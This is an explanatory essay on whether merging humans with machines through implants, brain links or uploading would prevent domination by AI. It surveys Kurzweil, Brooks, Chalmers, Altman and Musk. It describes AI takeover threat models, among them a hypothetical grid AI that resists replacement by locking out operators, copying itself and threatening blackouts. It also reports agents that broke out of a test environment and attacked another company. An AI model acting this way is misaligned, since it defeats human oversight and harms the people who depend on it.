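# Would merging humans with machines prevent domination by AI?

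## What merging with machines means and which dangers it is meant to avert

Some people argue that AI will not come to dominate humanity because humans and machines will merge. "Merger" here means any arrangement in which humans and AI are so closely coupled that they act as one system. People use the word for things as different as habitual smartphone use and the transfer of a mind to a computer. The idea is older than today's AI systems, and some companies that build brain implants now describe it as a long-term aim.

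The claim can be a prediction that humans will merge with machines, or are already doing so, and will therefore avoid domination. It can also be a proposal that people should merge with machines to escape domination. The two need different evidence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered both in a 2017 blog post. According to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), he wrote that the merge had already started, pointing to phones, social media and search engines, and that the world should take it far more seriously. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, reads the same post as an argument that merging is humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligent AI.

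The prediction fails if people reject the technology, or if it arrives after the AI it was supposed to offset. The proposal must also be better than the alternatives, such as building AI more slowly or making it safe by other means. Both assume that people who merged with machines could no longer be dominated, and evidence that merger is coming cannot establish that.

### Forms of merger

In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav looks for a published account of what it would mean for a human to merge with an AI, finds none, and instead sketches a spectrum from ordinary humans through humans with brain implants to software emulations of whole brains. A slightly finer scale has five steps, which differ in what passes between brain and machine and in how much of the original brain remains.

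The mildest form of merging is constant use of phones and chatbots, with signals still travelling through the eyes, ears and fingers. According to Torres, Altman has suggested that merger might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot. Such use may not change the person at all. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller 2025) distinguishes mere tools from enhancement, which raises a person's own mental abilities by technical or biological means. A calculator does multiplication for us without improving our own arithmetic. By this test, a chatbot that drafts someone's letters seems much like a calculator, though the paper notes that some philosophers count certain outside tools as parts of the mind.

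The next two steps need a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Read access is a machine's ability to record brain activity. In January 2024 a surgical robot sewed fine electrode threads into the motor cortex of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. He was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, and he moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go, as Vance describes in *The Merge*. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The company said it had worked with more than 30 participants. Permission for a trial is not approval of the implant, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

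Read access need not involve surgery. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to their AIs mainly by thought. Her new employer, Conduit, trains models to turn brain recordings taken from outside the skull into text. In her sketch of a working morning in 2027, a headband detects her confusion about a badly labelled plot and passes it to an AI agent, which fixes the plot. She calls such sketches optimistic, but even in them the AI's answer reaches her through her eyes, on a laptop screen.

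Write access is a machine's ability to change brain activity. Neuralink has announced an implant called Blindsight that would need write access, because it is meant to restore sight to people who are completely blind. It was waiting for regulators in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. In November 2026, Neuralink received a patent on a more ambitious design. Neurons grown outside the body would lie on the surface of the cortex and grow into the brain, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light. The patent doesn't show that anyone has made this work in a person. Write access also creates a danger, because, as niplav points out, an AI with hostile goals could use it to hijack the connected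 person, a route that read-only access closes.

Gradual replacement of brain tissue exists only as a thought experiment. In it, a surgeon replaces one neuron with an electronic part that responds to signals just as the neuron did, then replaces another, until no biological tissue remains. The grafted cells in Neuralink's patent would add to a brain without replacing any of it.

Mind uploading, the most extreme form of merging, means copying or transferring the working organisation of a brain to a computer. According to Torres, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to see brains uploaded to the cloud, and he has since signed up with Nectome, a company that is supposed to upload his when he dies. Nobody has yet uploaded a human mind.

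People often argue for one form of merger with evidence from another. Altman cites the phone in everyone's pocket as evidence that merger has begun, but Merge Labs, the company he co-founded, is pursuing a much closer form, a high-bandwidth BCI that would pass many bits of information per second between a person and a machine. The company describes its schedule as "in decades rather than years". Vance explains that Arbaugh's implant picks up electrical signals in the motor cortex so that he can steer a cursor, but then writes of AI "fused right into his brain". The implant only records signals, so if Arbaugh uses the cursor to open a chatbot, he is about as separate from it as anyone who types.

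The popularity of phones is decent evidence that people will adopt convenient machines, and Arbaugh's control of a cursor is good evidence that a computer can decode intended movement, but neither is much evidence about whether a machine could share in someone's thinking. niplav concludes that most proposals for merging people with AI through BCIs amount to faster interaction between the two, which is less than "merging" suggests.

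### Three dangers

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which Erler and Müller quote, doesn't specify how the superior intellect comes about, so a human with enough machinery attached would also count. Bostrom also allows for superintelligence limited to particular domains. Erler and Müller's examples include AlphaZero, a Google program that plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person and does nothing else.

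Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. These aims can conflict, because a developer may intend things that are bad for everyone else.

Most people who talk about domination by AI mean AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes. For example, an AI that runs a country's power grid might respond to its operators' plan to replace it by locking them out, copying itself to machines elsewhere and threatening blackouts if anyone interferes. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writing about "loss of control" concerns scenarios in which a capable and misaligned system takes over.

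In gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence step by step, without a moment of seizure, as AI takes over the work and decisions on which that influence rests. Companies replace their clerks and later their managers because their competitors have done so. Tax revenue comes to depend more on data centres than on wages, and ministers can ignore voters who no longer have jobs to strike from. This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asked. Chin and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on how the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences in this way. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and by that definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

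Humans are obsolete when AI can supply everything they contribute better or more cheaply. A translator is obsolete in her trade if all her clients can get better translations for free, and the worry is that this will happen in every trade. Erler and Müller give this worry as Musk's reason for wanting to merge humans with machines. Obsolescence makes disempowerment more likely, but either can occur without the other. A retired shareholder does no work but still has money and a vote, while a conscript is useful but has hardly any say.

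A remedy for one of these dangers may leave the others untouched, or make them worse. Perfectly obedient AI would rule out the takeover of the power grid, but it would also make AI workers more attractive to hire, which hastens obsolescence. Guaranteed incomes and strong voting rights might preserve people's influence while leaving them with nothing to contribute. An implant that doubled the translator's speed could keep her in business for a while, but it would do nothing about a misaligned AI in charge of the electricity. Advocates of merger as protection should therefore say which danger it protects against, and they haven't always stuck to one.

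### From March of the Machines to the brain-implant companies

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, published his book *March of the Machines* in March 1997 and summarised it in a newspaper article the next day, *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He argued that humans dominate other animals through intelligence alone and that machines will be more intelligent than humans. Switching them off will not be an option, he wrote, because a country that turned off its automated defences would be open to attack. The article ends with humans in slavery and offers no way out. In August 1998 a doctor put a glass capsule containing a radio chip under the skin of Warwick's arm, and for nine days the doors of his department opened and the lights came on as he approached. By October 1999 he was presenting implants as a possible rescue, in what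 he called "a race against time" with machines that he expected to match human brains in 20 to 30 years, according to Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999). He also told the magazine that linking up your brain changes who you are, although the capsule touched no nerve and only identified him to a building. A few months later, in *Cyborg 1.0*, Warwick proposed linking people by chip directly to intelligent machines, since otherwise they would become "second-class citizens", but he claimed only that his project gave humans a chance to hold on a bit longer. The abstract of a talk he gave in 2001 makes a stronger claim, that linked humans would stay in control of machines however intelligent the machines become (BCS Edinburgh, 2001). His 2002 experiment did reach the nervous system, through the nerves of his arm. When he closed his fist in New York, a robotic hand closed in Reading, 3,400 miles away,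 according to Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, and he says in Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick* that he could feel what the hand felt. According to the publisher's description, his book *I, Cyborg* is about whether humans can use technology to avoid obsolescence, which is a different danger from the slavery he described in 1997, though the remedy is much the same as the one he had proposed since 1999.

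Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and investors have since put a lot of money into the field. By Observer's figures, Neuralink reached a valuation of $9 billion after raising $650 million. Synchron, which places its devices in blood vessels, was worth nearly $1 billion. Merge Labs appeared in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding, some of it from OpenAI, and plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound so that nothing has to go into brain tissue. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil, a futurist who has long predicted merger, became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026. The start-up's interface would not require surgery. The companies' current work is much closer to ordinary medicine than their ambitions are. Neuralink and Synchron are both trying to restore abilities lost to paralysis, and Neuralink's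 implant is still experimental.

### Where people disagree

There are roughly four positions on merger. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Altman hold, in different ways, that merger would leave no separate AI to dominate humans. Musk and other advocates of brain links or enhancement expect separate AI to exist and want people to be able to keep up with it. Many who work on AI safety reply that joining a person to an unsafe AI does not make the AI safe, so it would still need to be aligned. Other critics accept that a merged successor might flourish but deny that it would be us. Much of the argument is about four questions. How much information could a brain link carry, and would it be ready before superintelligence is? Would the human part still contribute anything once the AI is stronger? Who would control the merged system? Who would merge, given that some people will refuse and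 others will lack access, and what would unmerged AI do in the meantime?

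## The view that merger would leave no separate AI to dominate us

A takeover requires one party to seize control from another, and Kurzweil, Brooks and Altman expect, or hope, that humans and AI will not remain separate. On this view, people will add each new machine ability to themselves as it appears, so they will themselves become superintelligent. Machine intelligence will be much like spectacles. Nobody worries that people who wear them will take over from people who don't, because anyone whose sight fails can get a pair. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that joining superintelligent systems would be better for us than any other place we could have in a world that contains them, though he does not predict that we will join them.

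### Kurzweil's route to a mostly non-biological mind

Kurzweil set out his argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept its two main dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He argues that the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown exponentially for about a century, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one technology reached its limits, another replaced it. He expects the trend to continue until a machine with the raw capacity of a human brain is cheap. Intelligence also requires software, and he expected brain scanners to show how the brain works in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. With both the hardware and the software, he predicted, engineers would have human-level AI by 2029.

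Computers get smaller as they get cheaper, and Kurzweil expects that the next step will come in the 2030s, when robots about the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They would connect remote computers to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of our perception, planning and language. A person could then use extra processing power to think about a hard problem, much as a phone uses a data centre for a hard search.

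The biological brain stays about as powerful as it is today, while the machinery attached to it keeps doubling in power. Suppose that the two are equal in some year and that the machine part doubles annually. Ten years later the machine part does 1,024 times as much as the brain, and biology supplies about 0.1% of the whole. Kurzweil said in 2024 that we would expand our intelligence a millionfold by 2045, which takes about 20 doublings and leaves the original brain with roughly a millionth of the total. He expects humans and machines to have essentially merged by that year, which is also his date for the "singularity", a period of change so fast that unaided people could not follow it.

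Kurzweil considers the result of a merger human, even though it could naturally be described as a computer with a small brain attached. He points out that a person with an artificial heart or a neural implant is still human, and he sees no particular number of tiny robots in the brain at which the person would stop being human. He also thinks that going beyond its limits is what distinguishes our species, and that replacing our biology is therefore typically human.

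The appeal to gradual change shows that any sharp line between human and machine would be arbitrary, but not that the two ends are alike. Nobody can say which lost hair makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald. Whether anyone would survive the change as the same person is a separate dispute. The risk of domination depends less on whether we call the result human than on what the machine part does. If it does nearly all the thinking, the person is safe only if it thinks on that person's behalf, and calling the whole system human is no evidence that it would.

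The four steps do not have equal support. Computing did get much cheaper, and the date of 2029 looks less odd than it once did. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and that most neuroscientists seemed to find estimates like Kurzweil's for copying a brain overoptimistic. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that we are now "in the singularity", though an industry analyst interviewed for the article disagreed.

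AI has advanced without the detailed copy of the brain that Kurzweil was counting on, which weakens the part of his argument about merger. If progress in AI had depended on understanding neurons, that knowledge would also have helped engineers build brain links, and the two technologies might have advanced together. Instead, AI systems write software and prove theorems, while a few dozen people with Neuralink implants use them to control cursors. No one has put a working robot of the kind Kurzweil describes into a human brain.

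### Brooks and the pure robots

In *People are Morphing into Machines* (2000), Rodney Brooks wrote that reporters always asked him whether clever robots would decide that people are useless and take over. Brooks, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, had come to think this would never happen, because there would be no people, in the old sense, for robots to take over from.

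Brooks's evidence was what people were already doing to their bodies. Thousands of deaf people could hear through cochlear implants, which connect electronics directly to nerves. Surgeons had begun trials of retina chips in blind people. A colleague who had lost both legs walked on prototype robotic ones. Brooks expected that schools would have to stop children from switching on internet implants during the SATs, the American university entrance tests. Not long afterwards, he thought, an implant might be all but compulsory for a new exam, the "Internet SATs". He expected moral battles, and thought some cultures would accept the technology sooner than others, as had happened with organ transplants, but he had no doubt about the outcome, barring an asteroid strike.

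Brooks then makes a different claim. He ends by predicting that "we (the robot-people) will be a step ahead of them (the pure robots)", which implies that separate machines will exist but people will be safe from them because people will be more capable. *Flesh and Machines*, the book he published two years later, is more modest when it discusses takeover. It says we need not worry about "mere robots" because we will have body plans and capabilities "easily able to match that of any robot". *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control*, a set of notes hosted by Stanford University, reproduces the passage. A reviewer for Mindjack (2003) nevertheless summarised the book's position as augmented humans staying "always one step ahead of the machine". The difference matters because a person who merely matches a hostile robot has no advantage over it.

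At other times Brooks said that humans and robots would merge into one kind of being. In *Quality of human life to improve when meek robots inherit the earth*, he told The Irish Times that this would be an enhanced, long-lived creature that was still basically human. Quional's *Book Review* quotes the book's closing message that the distinction between us and robots "is going to disappear".

The obvious argument that people with machine parts would keep their lead over robots is that engineers can attach to a person whatever they can build into a robot, and the person has a brain as well. This is a good argument if attaching the part is quick and has no drawbacks, but it usually isn't quick. A robot can be fitted with a new component the day the component leaves the factory, with no surgery, immune response or wait for regulatory approval. The brain can also be a drawback. A crewed fighter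 aircraft can carry every computer that a drone can, but its pilot will pass out in turns that the drone could survive. Whether the human part would slow a merged mind in the same way is one of the main disputes about merger.

Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, makes an argument that could support the idea that merged humans would keep a lead over pure robots, though he was trying to explain why robots and simulated creatures were still so unlike living things. Researchers might have set a few parameters wrongly, used environments that were too simple, lacked computing power, or missed something in their models of biology. He bet that they were missing a mathematical description of living systems that nobody had yet found, which he called "the juice". If he was right, a person with robot parts would have the juice that a pure robot lacked.

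The advantage would be temporary, however. Brooks believes that people are machines, so he thinks engineers could in principle build the juice into silicon and steel once they understand it. He also recalls a children's book that celebrated a bookkeeper with an abacus who had beaten an electronic calculator, and remarks that a human advantage in speed is "a losing proposition" when computers double in speed every two years. According to Times Higher Education's *Now monkeys control robots*, he expected the personal computer to overtake the brain in computational power within about 20 years, but he doubted that power alone would be enough. For intellectual work, at least, that doubt has held up poorly, because much of the progress in AI since then has come from using more computing power and more data.

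### Chalmers's four options

Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He identifies four options for humans in a world with either: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He then considers each from the standpoint of human self-interest.

Extinction needs little discussion. Under isolation, humans carry on with little or no contact with the superior systems, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Chalmers expects many people to dislike this because it would cut us off from progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, we share a world with the systems and deal with them as their inferiors. Chalmers objects that the systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than we do, which may make a shared life unworkable. If a system thought a thousand times faster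 than a person, an hour's meeting would seem to it to last about six weeks. He also objects that inferiority would greatly diminish the significance of our lives. He grants that it might be more attractive if the systems valued our happiness above everything else, but he would still much prefer to be their peer. The remaining option is integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves.

Chalmers argues for integration by eliminating the alternatives, and he rules out inferiority least firmly. Inferiority covers everything from slavery to a comfortable life among systems devoted to us. Chess players have been inferior to programs for decades and still enjoy chess. Chalmers's argument gives no reason to choose integration to someone who would be content with that arrangement in the rest of life. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he presents his choice as a preference, with his reasons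 for it.

His reasoning also supports only the most extreme kinds of merger. If the problem is that brains are slow, a headband or an implant won't solve it, because we would still depend on a slow brain. Chalmers accepts this, writing that to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems in the long run, we would probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely, by replacing the brain bit by bit or by scanning it into a computer.

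Even then, there would be separate AI. Chalmers wants humans to be peers of AI systems, which assumes those systems still exist. He gives people a reason to merge but doesn't support the prediction that merger would leave no separate AI to fear.

Chalmers makes another argument in the same paper that bears more directly on domination. He distinguishes AI that people create by enhancing or emulating human beings from AI that they design from scratch. An enhanced human would probably keep the basic values of the person it started from. These values are flawed, but the flaws are ones "that we understand well", whereas a designed system might value scientific progress and not care whether humans exist. If the first superintelligence had once been human, we would at least know what sort of thing it wanted. This seems the best reason any of the four writers gives to think that merger would reduce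 the danger, and not just that taking part would be pleasant.

Chalmers doesn't treat merger as a guarantee, because values might not last through successive upgrades. In a crisis, for example, an enhanced human might have to create a powerful successor without time to get its values right. He also limits his case to self-interest. If the choice were between enhancing humans and creating an objectively better species, he thinks the moral argument could favor either.

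### Altman's one team

Altman's 2017 post, *The Merge*, which happens to share its title with Vance's article on brain implants, is only a page or two long. Its central argument has roughly these steps:

1. Unless people destroy themselves first, they will build AI that is more intelligent than they are.
2. Humanity and that AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
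3. Two species in that position will come into conflict.
4. If they merge, they can instead be one team whose members care about each other's well-being.

Altman concludes that a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He suggests that humans may otherwise turn out to have been the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

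The claim that AI will want dominance needs more defence than Altman gives it. Evolution shaped animals to compete for territory and rank, but an AI need not care about either. Altman writes that today's algorithms optimise for whatever their creators tell them to. His argument doesn't have to depend on this claim, however. Nearly any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and less interference, so an AI could compete with us without caring about status. Chalmers similarly notes that humans and AI systems in the same physical world might compete for space and energy.

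The more serious gap is that merging with an AI wouldn't by itself make it care about us. When a company buys its rival, the two workforces share an employer but may go on detesting each other. Altman asks for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and that caring is an extra condition that the merger doesn't supply. If people knew how to make an AI care about everyone's well-being, a separate AI with that trait would be safe to live beside, so merging would be optional.

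A supporter of Altman could answer that a merged system would have a motive to look after its human parts, as people look after their livers. That is plausible for as long as the system needs those parts. If it stopped needing them, it might discard them, as people let surgeons take out an appendix.

Altman's examples of a merge already under way also look a good deal like the domination that merging is supposed to prevent. He writes that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when". He admits that he finds it very hard to resist the algorithms, and in a footnote he laments what has happened to his attention span. He could fairly reply that he wants a *successful* merge, which he says we have yet to figure out. That reply makes the essay a call for research and for the worldwide coordination he asks for, more than a reason to be reassured.

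In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres sees this as an attempt to calm people alarmed by AI-related layoffs, and contrasts it with Altman's earlier talk of designing our own descendants. The two statements need not contradict each other, since Altman's essay counts even using phones and chatbots as merging.

They describe the danger differently, though. If OpenAI's systems are tools and remain tools, they won't want to be the dominant species, so the conflict that Altman predicted in 2017 never starts and nobody has to merge to avoid it. If superhuman AI will be more like a species, as he then assumed, the 2026 statement describes only what OpenAI would like to build, which may not be what it gets. Some evidence suggests that the distinction between a tool and a species is hard to maintain. In July 2026,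 agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed stressed that the agents were still pursuing a task that humans had assigned, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. On his account, they attacked another company without having any goals of their own.

### Conflict among the merged

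Even if everyone merged in time, they could still fight one another, as humans have throughout history despite being one species. Altman expects conflict when two parties want something that only one can have, and two governments of merged citizens could be in that position. Chalmers also expects new grounds for disagreement. A person running on a computer who valued self-preservation might come to care more about other people on computers than about people with bodies. Designers could widen such differences by making many copies of one person or by adjusting a copy's values after setting it up.

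A person closely coupled to a machine can still take orders from someone else. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks predicted that people in poor countries would earn their living by steering household robots in rich ones over the internet. These workers would act through a machine all day, on the householder's instructions. Brooks thought the work would be relatively well paid and would spare people dirty and tiring labour. Mindjack's reviewer, who quotes the passage, called him "remarkably uninformed" about working conditions in such countries. Even if Brooks is right about the wages, the robot would not make the worker more powerful than the householder.

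One can reply that merger was supposed to protect people from AI, and that domination by other people who have merged with machines is a different problem, one we have some experience with. Humans have laws, treaties, trade and deterrence for dealing with rivals whose needs resemble their own, and none of these was designed for a mind without such needs. This is a fair answer to the claim that merger would achieve nothing.

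But laws and treaties work best when no party is strong enough to ignore all the others. At the doubling rate used above, a group that merged ten years before its neighbours would have machinery about a thousand times as powerful as theirs when they began to merge. The group might still be a threat to them even though it was human.

A bolder reply is that merger would leave no separate individuals, and therefore no rivals. An essayist for Edge writes that "Us versus the machines is the wrong mental model", since people and their devices are becoming parts of a single connected brain. The essayist argues that intelligence grows with every connection, so a society can be smarter than a person, and intelligent machines would gain more by drawing on what humans contribute than by destroying them. Torres expects a similar outcome for uploaded minds, which could share memories and personality traits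 so easily that everyone would merge into one digital hive, but presents this as a warning.

The Edge essayist favours merger but is frank about life in the connected brain. Each morning the essayist chooses to open a computer, then surrenders much of their will to it. In future, a hybrid intelligence might ask people to have children it has had edited to be more creative and less aggressive. People may look back fondly on the days when they owned their time. The essayist predicts that the distinctively human contribution will gradually fade, "and by that time, we may not actually care".

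Nobody in this story seizes power, and there is no separate AI that could. But the people in it can no longer count on achieving their own goals, which is a loss of control in Chin and colleagues' sense. So the absence of a separate AI would rule out a takeover by one, but not gradual disempowerment. The Edge essayist also comes close to describing obsolescence.

### Which comes first

Implants are becoming more capable, phones are everywhere, and people seem willing to put machines in and on their bodies. Brooks inferred from trends like these that we would never face robots as a separate group. But even if these trends continue, AI could advance faster than people merge with machines, leaving a separate AI that could dominate us.

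Kurzweil's own dates have this problem. He puts human-level AI in 2029 and the merger in 2045, which leaves 16 years in which machines are at least our equals and most of our thinking is still biological. The problem is worse for Altman, who says that the singularity is already here, while Merge Labs describes its work on brain interfaces as a matter of decades. Chalmers saw the difficulty in 2010. He wanted human-based AI to come first, but he thought it "entirely possible" that AI designed from scratch would arrive sooner, and that it was probably unrealistic to deter people from working on it.

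Kurzweil's defenders can say that the 16 years overstate the gap. He expects devices in the brain during the 2030s, and human-level AI in 2029 would not be superintelligent. The length of the dangerous period then depends on how quickly AI gets from human level to far beyond it. Chalmers allowed decades for each step for the sake of argument, but he thought that "within years" would not be unreasonable, and he noted that some people expected the last step to take days. If they are right, a brain link that arrives even five years late would be of little use.

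Altman could respond differently by drawing on his 2025 post "The Gentle Singularity," where he argued that the transformation would be gradual, with each new capability becoming routine before the next one arrived. On this view, AI never develops apart from us, because hundreds of millions of people use it, correct it and rely on it at every stage. This makes a sudden break between humans and AI less likely. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, whose chatbot is among the most widely used products in the world. OpenAI stopped the agents by shutting them down, and everyday use of its chatbot did nothing to stop them.

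People could also change the order by delaying AI. Chalmers's maxims for getting through an intelligence explosion include building human-based AI first if possible, giving AI human-friendly values if not, and "Go slow". If governments and companies could agree to slow AI down, merger might have time to catch up. Their safety would depend on keeping up the delay until the neuroscience was ready.

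The strongest reply is that it may not matter whether merger comes before or after superhuman AI. Chalmers allows that integration could come afterward, perhaps because people had designed the AI to value our enhancement. Such a system might solve in months problems of brain surgery and decoding that would take human researchers decades. This route to merger is coherent and possibly the fastest, but it requires the first superhuman AI to be separate from us and well disposed enough to raise us to its level. By the time people merged, they would already have survived the danger that merger was meant to avert, so something else must have protected them.

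## The view that brain links and enhancement would let people keep up

Other advocates of merger expect AI to remain separate from people and stronger than them, and they want to make people a better match for it. The physicist Stephen Hawking took this view in a 2001 interview with the German magazine *Focus*, warning that computers were improving much faster than human brains and might one day take over. He recommended genetic engineering to make people more capable, and direct links between brains and computers so that artificial brains would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it. Musk was arguing for such links by 2016, and in 2017 he publicly explained why he had founded Neuralink.

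"Keeping up" can mean staying strong enough to resist hostile AI. It can also mean staying useful and understanding what is going on when AI is friendly but far more capable than people. Musk has promised both at different times, although the second is a much smaller promise.

### Musk's argument from slow thumbs

Musk gave his fullest account to the blogger Tim Urban, who published it in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017). In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he should help develop it in a good way. He feared that a small group would monopolise AI or that the AI itself would "go rogue". Urban presents OpenAI, which Musk co-founded with Altman, as Musk's answer to the first danger and Neuralink as his answer to the second.

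The argument for Neuralink starts from how slowly people get information out of their heads, for example by typing on a phone with two thumbs. An AI that thinks far faster would spend nearly all its time waiting for input, so in Musk's words it is "just going to go by itself, because it's too slow to talk to". A high-bandwidth link would let the person take part in the AI's thinking, and a close enough link would make the AI part of the person. Musk expected that the more closely the two worked together, the less the AI would be something "other" and the less likely it would be to turn on people.

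This view rests partly on a reasonable concern about delay. If an AI has to make a thousand decisions an hour and asking a person takes a minute, its owner will stop having it ask. A faster link would make asking quicker, so people might stay involved in more decisions for longer. That would help somewhat against gradual disempowerment.

Musk's other claim, that separateness makes an AI hostile, has the same weakness as Altman's hope for one team, because a closer connection doesn't by itself make an AI care about people. Musk asked how anyone could ensure that separate, vastly more intelligent AIs don't have goals contrary to ours, but the same question applies to an AI connected to a human brain by a very fast link.

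Urban raised a different doubt, pointing out that even with an interface to the whole brain, a person would still think much more slowly than a computer. Musk conceded that bandwidth wouldn't solve every problem, but called the plan "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in any other direction. niplav answers that other directions may do more good for the same effort. niplav's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, which would be useful in many scenarios whether or not anyone has an implant.

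### The AI as a third layer of the mind

Urban explains Musk's idea with a simple model of the brain. The limbic system produces feelings and urges such as hunger and fear. The cortex reasons and plans. Musk wants to add a third, digital layer, with electrodes in the brain that connect over the internet to a customised AI system.

The new layer might feel like part of the person. Nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", and Urban suggests that someone with a third layer would likewise feel that they, not their AI, had solved a problem. If the AI disagreed with the person's plan for work, the disagreement would feel like their own indecision. Urban admits that he finds this idea hard to keep in mind. It made sense to him one night, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he was back to imagining an outside system that talked to him.

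Even if Urban's first impression was right, feeling that a thought is one's own is poor evidence that it is. In the same post, he warns that a hacker with access to someone's brain interface might change their vote, leaving them with strong feelings about the candidate without knowing why. An AI could likewise be fully part of a person's experience while serving someone else's interests.

It also matters how much of the AI's thinking the person would share. Urban and the technology writer Ramez Naam worked out four levels of access to online knowledge:

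1. The answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye.
2. The person asks and, a second later, simply knows the answer, as if remembering it.
3. The delay disappears, and the person can't tell whether a fact came from memory or from the internet.
4. The person understands something complex, as if they had read all of *Moby Dick* and formed opinions about it.

Naam thinks the fourth level will take a very long time, if it ever comes, yet Musk's third layer seems to depend on it. An investor who can recall every line of a company's accounts may still miss the fraud in them, and someone with instant access to every fact about a superintelligent AI's plan might be in the same position.

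Musk said that the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system. The cortex is newer and cleverer than the limbic system but hasn't got rid of it. Much of what the cortex does serves the limbic system's drives, since people use their intelligence to find food, safety and company. If AI stood in the same relation to us, it would devote itself to our wishes.

niplav calls the comparison "leaky". An optimiser is a system that looks for whatever actions best achieve its goal, and the limbic system does not face a cleverer optimiser with other goals. The two layers developed from the same genes in the same body, and neither can survive without the other, so natural selection had no reason to set them against each other. An AI would come out of a company's training process and could carry on perfectly well if its user died. A fast connection would reproduce none of the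 conditions that keep the cortex on the limbic system's side.

Besides, the cortex doesn't always serve the limbic system. Naam looked forward to setting his hunger by voice command and having the interface turn down his sugar cravings. His cortex would then be using a machine to silence an inconvenient limbic signal. This precedent isn't encouraging for humans, since we are the limbic system in Musk's comparison.

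Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues mathematically that links alone would not let people keep up. A link can add any amount of machine capacity to the brain's own processing capacity, Φ. But Kitamura assumes that the processing that makes a decision validly the person's own has to happen in the brain. The brain must also handle its traffic with the machine, and it can handle at most Φ of that. However powerful the machine becomes, the amount of decision-making to which a person can genuinely consent is therefore at most the fixed number *g*(Φ, Φ), where *g* is a function that increases with both brain capacity and traffic.

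Kitamura also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, so it must eventually pass any fixed level. After that, people with brain links can match AI only by letting the machine decide for them. He proposes enlarging the brain too, using organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He assumes they can grow without limit, though he expects larger ones to put the owner's identity at greater risk.

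The model isn't based on any experiment, and its result follows almost directly from its assumption about consent. Musk would presumably reject that assumption, on the grounds that if the AI layer really is you, its decisions are as much yours as those made in your brain. The model does help identify the disagreement, since Musk's plan works only if a decision can belong to a person whose brain had no part in making it.

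### From existential threat to going along for the ride

In 2017 Musk already worried both that AI might turn on people and that people would be "left behind" and become useless, or like a pet. He gave the example of a house cat, and added that this would be a good outcome.

The following year he emphasised the more violent danger. Axios' *Elon Musk* summarises an interview for "Axios on HBO" in which he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He compared our prospects with those of the other primates, which lost most of their territory when humans became much smarter and which now live in small patches of jungle or in zoos. He thought that Neuralink's interface was probably about a decade away, and added that phones and computers were already a third layer of sorts.

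By July 2019 the promise had changed. At a Neuralink presentation that Verdict reported on, Musk said, "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind." He hoped the scenario would be benign, in which case, he said, a high-bandwidth link would let people "go along for the ride" and give them the option of merging with AI.

The 2018 statement presents the link as a way to make the outcome good, while the 2019 statement assumes something else has already done so and the link only improves people's place in it. The later claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require the link to change AI's goals. But it offers much less to someone worried about takeover, because going along with AI would give people no say in what it does.

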